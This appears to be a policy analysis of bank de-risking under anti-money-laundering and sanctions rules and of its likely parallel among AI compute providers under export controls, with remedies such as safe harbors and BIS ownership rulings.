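Correspondent accounts, which let foreign banks make dollar payments, have declined around the world. The Bank for International Settlements counted about 20 percent fewer active correspondent banks in 2018 than in 2011, although the value of payments rose. In a 2015 World Bank survey, about half of the national banking authorities reported a decline. These figures do not show the cause. *De-Risking by Banks in Emerging Markets* (Starnes, Kurdyla and Alexander, 2018) attributes the decline to higher capital requirements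 as well as the cost of AML checks.

The effect on trade is easier to measure. Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Relationships*, asked banks in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey how many correspondent banks they had lost, and mapped the banks' branches. They then compared exporters in towns where a bank had lost a correspondent with similar exporters in towns where none had. Their main sample contained 23,751 firms.

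In the year of the loss, firms in the affected towns were 3.8 percentage points less likely to export than the comparison firms. After four years the gap was 35.2 points. Export revenue was 53 percent lower after two years, including firms that had stopped exporting. Domestic sales offset only part of the lost revenue. After four years, the affected firms employed 11.8 percent fewer people. In a newer version, forthcoming in the *Review of Financial Studies*, Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues add that some firms closed.

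The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In a simpler model in the 2023 paper, the probability of exporting falls by 11.2 percentage points on average over the period. One of the paper's two main methods also shows a small difference in trend between the towns before any correspondent bank left. But the paper controls for the health of local banks, so a general shortage of credit is unlikely to explain the results.

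It is harder to say how far AML rules caused the correspondents to leave. Borchert and colleagues trace the wave of departures to June 2014, when the United States fined the French bank BNP Paribas $8.9 billion for violating sanctions on Sudan, Cuba and Iran. Banks may therefore have been reacting to sanctions enforcement as much as to AML rules. The researchers also surveyed 91 banks in 28 economies that depend on correspondents. Thirty-seven percent said their own business was too small to justify the cost of additional due diligence, and 32 percent blamed stricter AML enforcement. Only 3 percent blamed weaker demand from their own customers. However, the banks that lost the service may not know the correspondents' real reasons.

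Local banks found it hard to replace the correspondent banks they lost. In an earlier survey of 93 local banks, *How the withdrawal of global correspondent banks hurts Emerging Europe* (Borchert, de Haas and colleagues, 2021) found that new partners from Russia and Austria made up for only part of the loss.

### Charities and money transmitters

Just Security cites a 2015 World Bank study that found about 28 percent of remittance companies, and 45 percent of their agents, had no access to banking services. Just Security also reports that 62.5 percent of non-profit organisations faced obstacles to financial services in 2020. For charities, these obstacles are more often delayed transfers than closed accounts, so the share that lost their banks is smaller. Neither figure shows how many refusals the AML rules caused.

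When nearly all banks drop the same kind of customer, that customer's transactions can become harder to trace, as happened with Somali-American money transmitters. In 2012, during a famine in Somalia, the transmitters warned that banks were closing their accounts. The Treasury replied that no agency had asked for the closures and that it could not force a bank to keep a customer. The transmitters now rely mainly on cash couriers, who leave far fewer records for investigators than a bank does.

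### The Treasury's explanation

The 2020 Act required the Treasury to produce a strategy on de-risking. U.S. Treasury (2023) consulted more than three dozen organisations, including banks, charities and regulators, and concluded that profitability was the primary factor in banks' decisions. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* (2023), by lawyers at Ballard Spahr, accuses the Treasury of ignoring its own part in the problem, arguing that heavy regulation, erratic enforcement and examiners who judge in hindsight create the costs banks are avoiding. Just Security reads the strategy more generously, as an admission that government policy helps determine which accounts are profitable.

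Much of this dispute is about how to describe the same account. In the earlier example, each small transmitter would earn the bank $2,000 a year with no AML rules, but earns it $500 after the checks and loses it $500 once the bank allows for the fine. A bank that drops the transmitter could truthfully tell the Treasury that the account was unprofitable. Interviews cannot show how many such accounts banks would keep if the rules changed, and the Treasury did not estimate the number.

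The strategy's twelve recommendations include more consistent examinations, longer notice before closures and regular counts of banking relationships. The counts would be especially useful because they could show whether refusals rose after a rule change.

### The 2025 order on fair access to banking

In August 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14331 to stop banks closing accounts for political reasons. The order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (Federal Register, 2025), defines "politicized or unlawful debanking" as restricting services because of a customer's political or religious beliefs, or because the bank disfavours the customer's lawful business for political reasons. It told regulators to look for banks with such policies and, where the law allows, punish them. According to Covington's *Executive Order Raises Temperature on Debanking Issues* (2025), the order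 covers more firms than a fair-access rule from the end of Trump's first term, which the Biden administration put on hold.

The order would probably do little for the transmitter in Minneapolis. A bank that refuses all small transmitters because they are expensive to check is not making a political decision. The order says that banks should make "individualized, objective, and risk-based" decisions, which is the opposite of de-risking, but it directs penalties only at debanking that breaks existing law.

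Another provision, which tells regulators to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance and manuals, could help more. In GAO's survey, 68 percent of the border banks that closed accounts cited the reputational risk of the type of customer. But banks could instead say that a customer falls outside their risk tolerance, the reason 88 percent gave for limiting or refusing accounts.

The order also alleges that the government used banks for political surveillance. According to the order, officials suggested flagging people whose payments mentioned "Trump" or "MAGA", even without specific evidence of a crime.

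### Immigration status becomes a risk factor

In May 2026, Executive Order 14406 (*Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System*, Federal Register) directed the Treasury to warn banks about customers without permission to work in the United States. It also called for rules allowing banks to ask about immigration status when other signs of risk justify it.

The warning came in a 5 June advisory from FinCEN (2026) and three banking agencies. Most of the advisory covers identity theft and payroll fraud involving unauthorized workers and their employers. A separate section covers the individual taxpayer identification number (ITIN), which the Internal Revenue Service gives to foreigners who need to file taxes but cannot get a Social Security number. The advisory encourages banks to consider whether a customer's use of an ITIN is a sign of risk.

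Some employers commit payroll tax fraud by paying workers through shell companies. Financial firms reported more than $2.5 billion in suspicious activity linked to such schemes in 2025. In one case, shell companies cashed about $89 million in cheques and cost the government more than $38 million. One warning sign that fits these schemes well is a small, new company writing cheques under $1,000 to large numbers of people.

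Other warning signs are much broader. One describes a customer who works in a trade such as farming or construction, opened an account with an ITIN and does little with it except send money abroad. This would fit many people who are simply supporting their families. FinCEN says that no single sign is enough and that customers of the same type don't all carry the same risk, but it also encourages banks to send tips about employers to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

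According to Sanneh (2026), in *Compliance expectations muddied with immigration advisory*, banks do not have to verify citizenship, but it is unclear what regulators now expect of them, especially for smaller banks. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Issues Advisory on Employment of Non-Work Authorized Populations* tells banks to expect closer scrutiny of individual taxpayer identification numbers (ITINs). Compliance Alliance's *FinCEN Advisory Raises Screening, Fair Banking Concerns* describes a fear that banks would become "immigration-adjacent screeners".

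If an account earns $50 a year and an additional review costs $60, a bank loses money on every ITIN customer it reviews, even if it suspects none of them, so it has a financial reason to de-risk. Collecting more information also carries a risk. In discussing FinCEN's November 2026 proposal to write part of this policy into the ownership rule, WilmerHale warns that a future administration or state authorities may question why a bank asked about immigration status.

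Banks had long accepted ITINs as ordinary identification numbers. The advisory gave that number a second use without adding anything to the form. The same could happen with a compute identification system if immigration or tax officials later wanted the records of foreign customers' addresses and logins that providers kept to help catch hackers. Congress could restrict by statute which agencies may use the records and for what. A president could not remove those limits by order, though a later Congress could repeal them.

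### Who might lose access to computing power

A large compute customer is worth far more than a small money transmitter, but the provider may also have far more to lose. Suppose a customer rents 800 H100s at $2 per chip-hour. It pays about $14 million a year, of which $2.8 million is profit. If a violation of the 2026 remote-access rule would cost the operator $500 million in lost business, because it could no longer buy American chips, refusing the customer pays once the chance of that exceeds

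$2.8 million ÷ $500 million = 0.56 percent

or about 1 in 180. A $20,000 investigation is worth the money if it brings the chance below that level. The rule's "knowledge" standard should protect an operator that investigates honestly and is deceived, but the operator may doubt that officials will see it that way afterwards.

Firms with Chinese investors are the most obvious candidates for refusal. A Paris start-up in which a Shenzhen fund holds 10 percent may have no Chinese parent, in which case it does not count towards the limit. To confirm this, the provider has to trace who owns the other 90 percent, and it is quicker to turn away every firm with a Chinese shareholder.

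Providers could misuse warning signs in ways that harm foreign academics. The 2026 rule depends on where an organisation has its headquarters, so a Chinese researcher who uses a German university's account should not trigger it. But Egan and Heim's warning signs include ties to research institutions in a country of concern. A cautious provider could refuse a customer because of such a tie, even though the sign was meant to prompt questions. The provider might decide that a laboratory with 16 chips brings in too little business to justify consulting a lawyer.

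Start-ups in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face a different problem, because chip shipments to these countries now need a licence. Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for users with a US headquarters or parent. A Malaysian start-up can still rent from an American company's data centre in Malaysia, or from an operator in Portugal, but it may find fewer local suppliers. This matters if its customers' data has to stay in the country. Such a shortage would be a direct result of government policy. De-risking would occur if providers elsewhere began refusing customers because they had a Malaysian or Singaporean address.

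The remote-access rule is new, so any figures on refusals under it would cover only a few weeks. DayOne dropped Megaspeed's Malaysian unit after the US listed Megaspeed itself and several of its units, so that decision does not count as de-risking. Until there is a longer record, the banking evidence supports a prediction about compute but does not prove it. BIS could ask large providers to start counting the applicants they refuse, by country and reason, as a baseline for later figures.

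### Whether having few suppliers makes refusal worse

If each provider refuses a customer with probability *r*, and they decide independently, the chance that all *n* of them refuse is

rⁿ

If each provider has a 50 percent chance of refusing a customer, a customer who tries five providers has about a 3 percent chance of being refused by all of them. For a customer who tries twenty, the chance is about one in a million. A market with few suppliers therefore looks more likely to shut customers out.

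The United States has thousands of banks, yet the Somali-American money transmitters still could not find reliable accounts. The banks faced the same penalties and examiners with similar concerns, so their decisions were not independent. If compute providers all use the same list of warning signs, a customer who fails one provider's checks will fail every other's, however many providers there are. Most providers also depend on Nvidia for their best chips, which gives them another reason to behave alike. If they also shared lists of rejected customers, one provider's mistake could lead all the others to reject a start-up.

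One advantage of concentration is that a big cloud company can employ people who understand Chinese shareholdings, whereas several of the border banks in GAO's study turned customers away because they lacked the staff to check them. A refused compute customer also has more alternatives than someone without a bank account. It can use older chips or pay for access to someone else's model, though neither may suit a start-up that needs to train its own model.

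### Testing the safeguards

A safe harbor would protect a provider from punishment if it had carried out specified checks, even if the customer turned out to be an offender. In the banking example, this removes the $1 million fine, so each transmitter is worth $500 again and the bank keeps all 1,000, including the launderer. A provider might also do the listed checks and ignore other obvious facts, in which case BIS should withdraw the protection. Just Security recommends a related tool for banks, letters in which an agency says it will not act against a particular transaction. Neither remedy helps customers who pay less than it costs to check them.

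Giving reasons for refusal takes little effort and helps honest customers most. If a provider says that it could not establish where the start-up's parent has its headquarters, the start-up can send the missing documents. A front company could use the same explanation to learn which detail exposed it. A provider can reduce this risk by naming the missing information without revealing how it became suspicious. Compute providers have more freedom here than banks, which must keep SARs secret. But an explanation doesn't help a start-up if the true reason is that the provider doesn't serve Singapore companies.

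An appeal to the provider would probably achieve little, because the provider's costs and fears would be the same the second time. An appeal to BIS could achieve more, because BIS could rule that a start-up has no parent in a restricted country, and the start-up could show that ruling to any provider. One investigation would then replace several, and the provider would no longer have to fear that BIS would later fault its decision. The ruling would have to expire after a year or when the ownership changed. BIS would also need a short deadline, because a young company may not survive a six-month wait. The redress in the 2024 cloud proposal covered only failed verification and stolen identities.

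A ruling of this kind would not force any provider to accept the customer. A legal duty to serve would go further, but providers sometimes have good reasons to refuse, such as unpaid bills, and an unwilling provider could quote a price too high for the customer to pay.

A public provider of last resort would serve customers whom private firms refuse even though the law allows them to rent. The Treasury's 2023 strategy raised a similar idea for banking, in which publicly chartered corporations would handle payments for several small countries at once so that the combined revenue would justify the checks. A modest version for compute would not be very expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, giving 100 research teams 16 H100s each for a year would cost about $28 million.

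The public provider would still have to investigate its users, or it would attract the customers that private firms were right to refuse. American taxpayers might object to paying for foreign laboratories, so a customer's own government would be a more likely sponsor. But in Malaysia or Brazil, a public provider without an American parent would need a US licence to import the chips.
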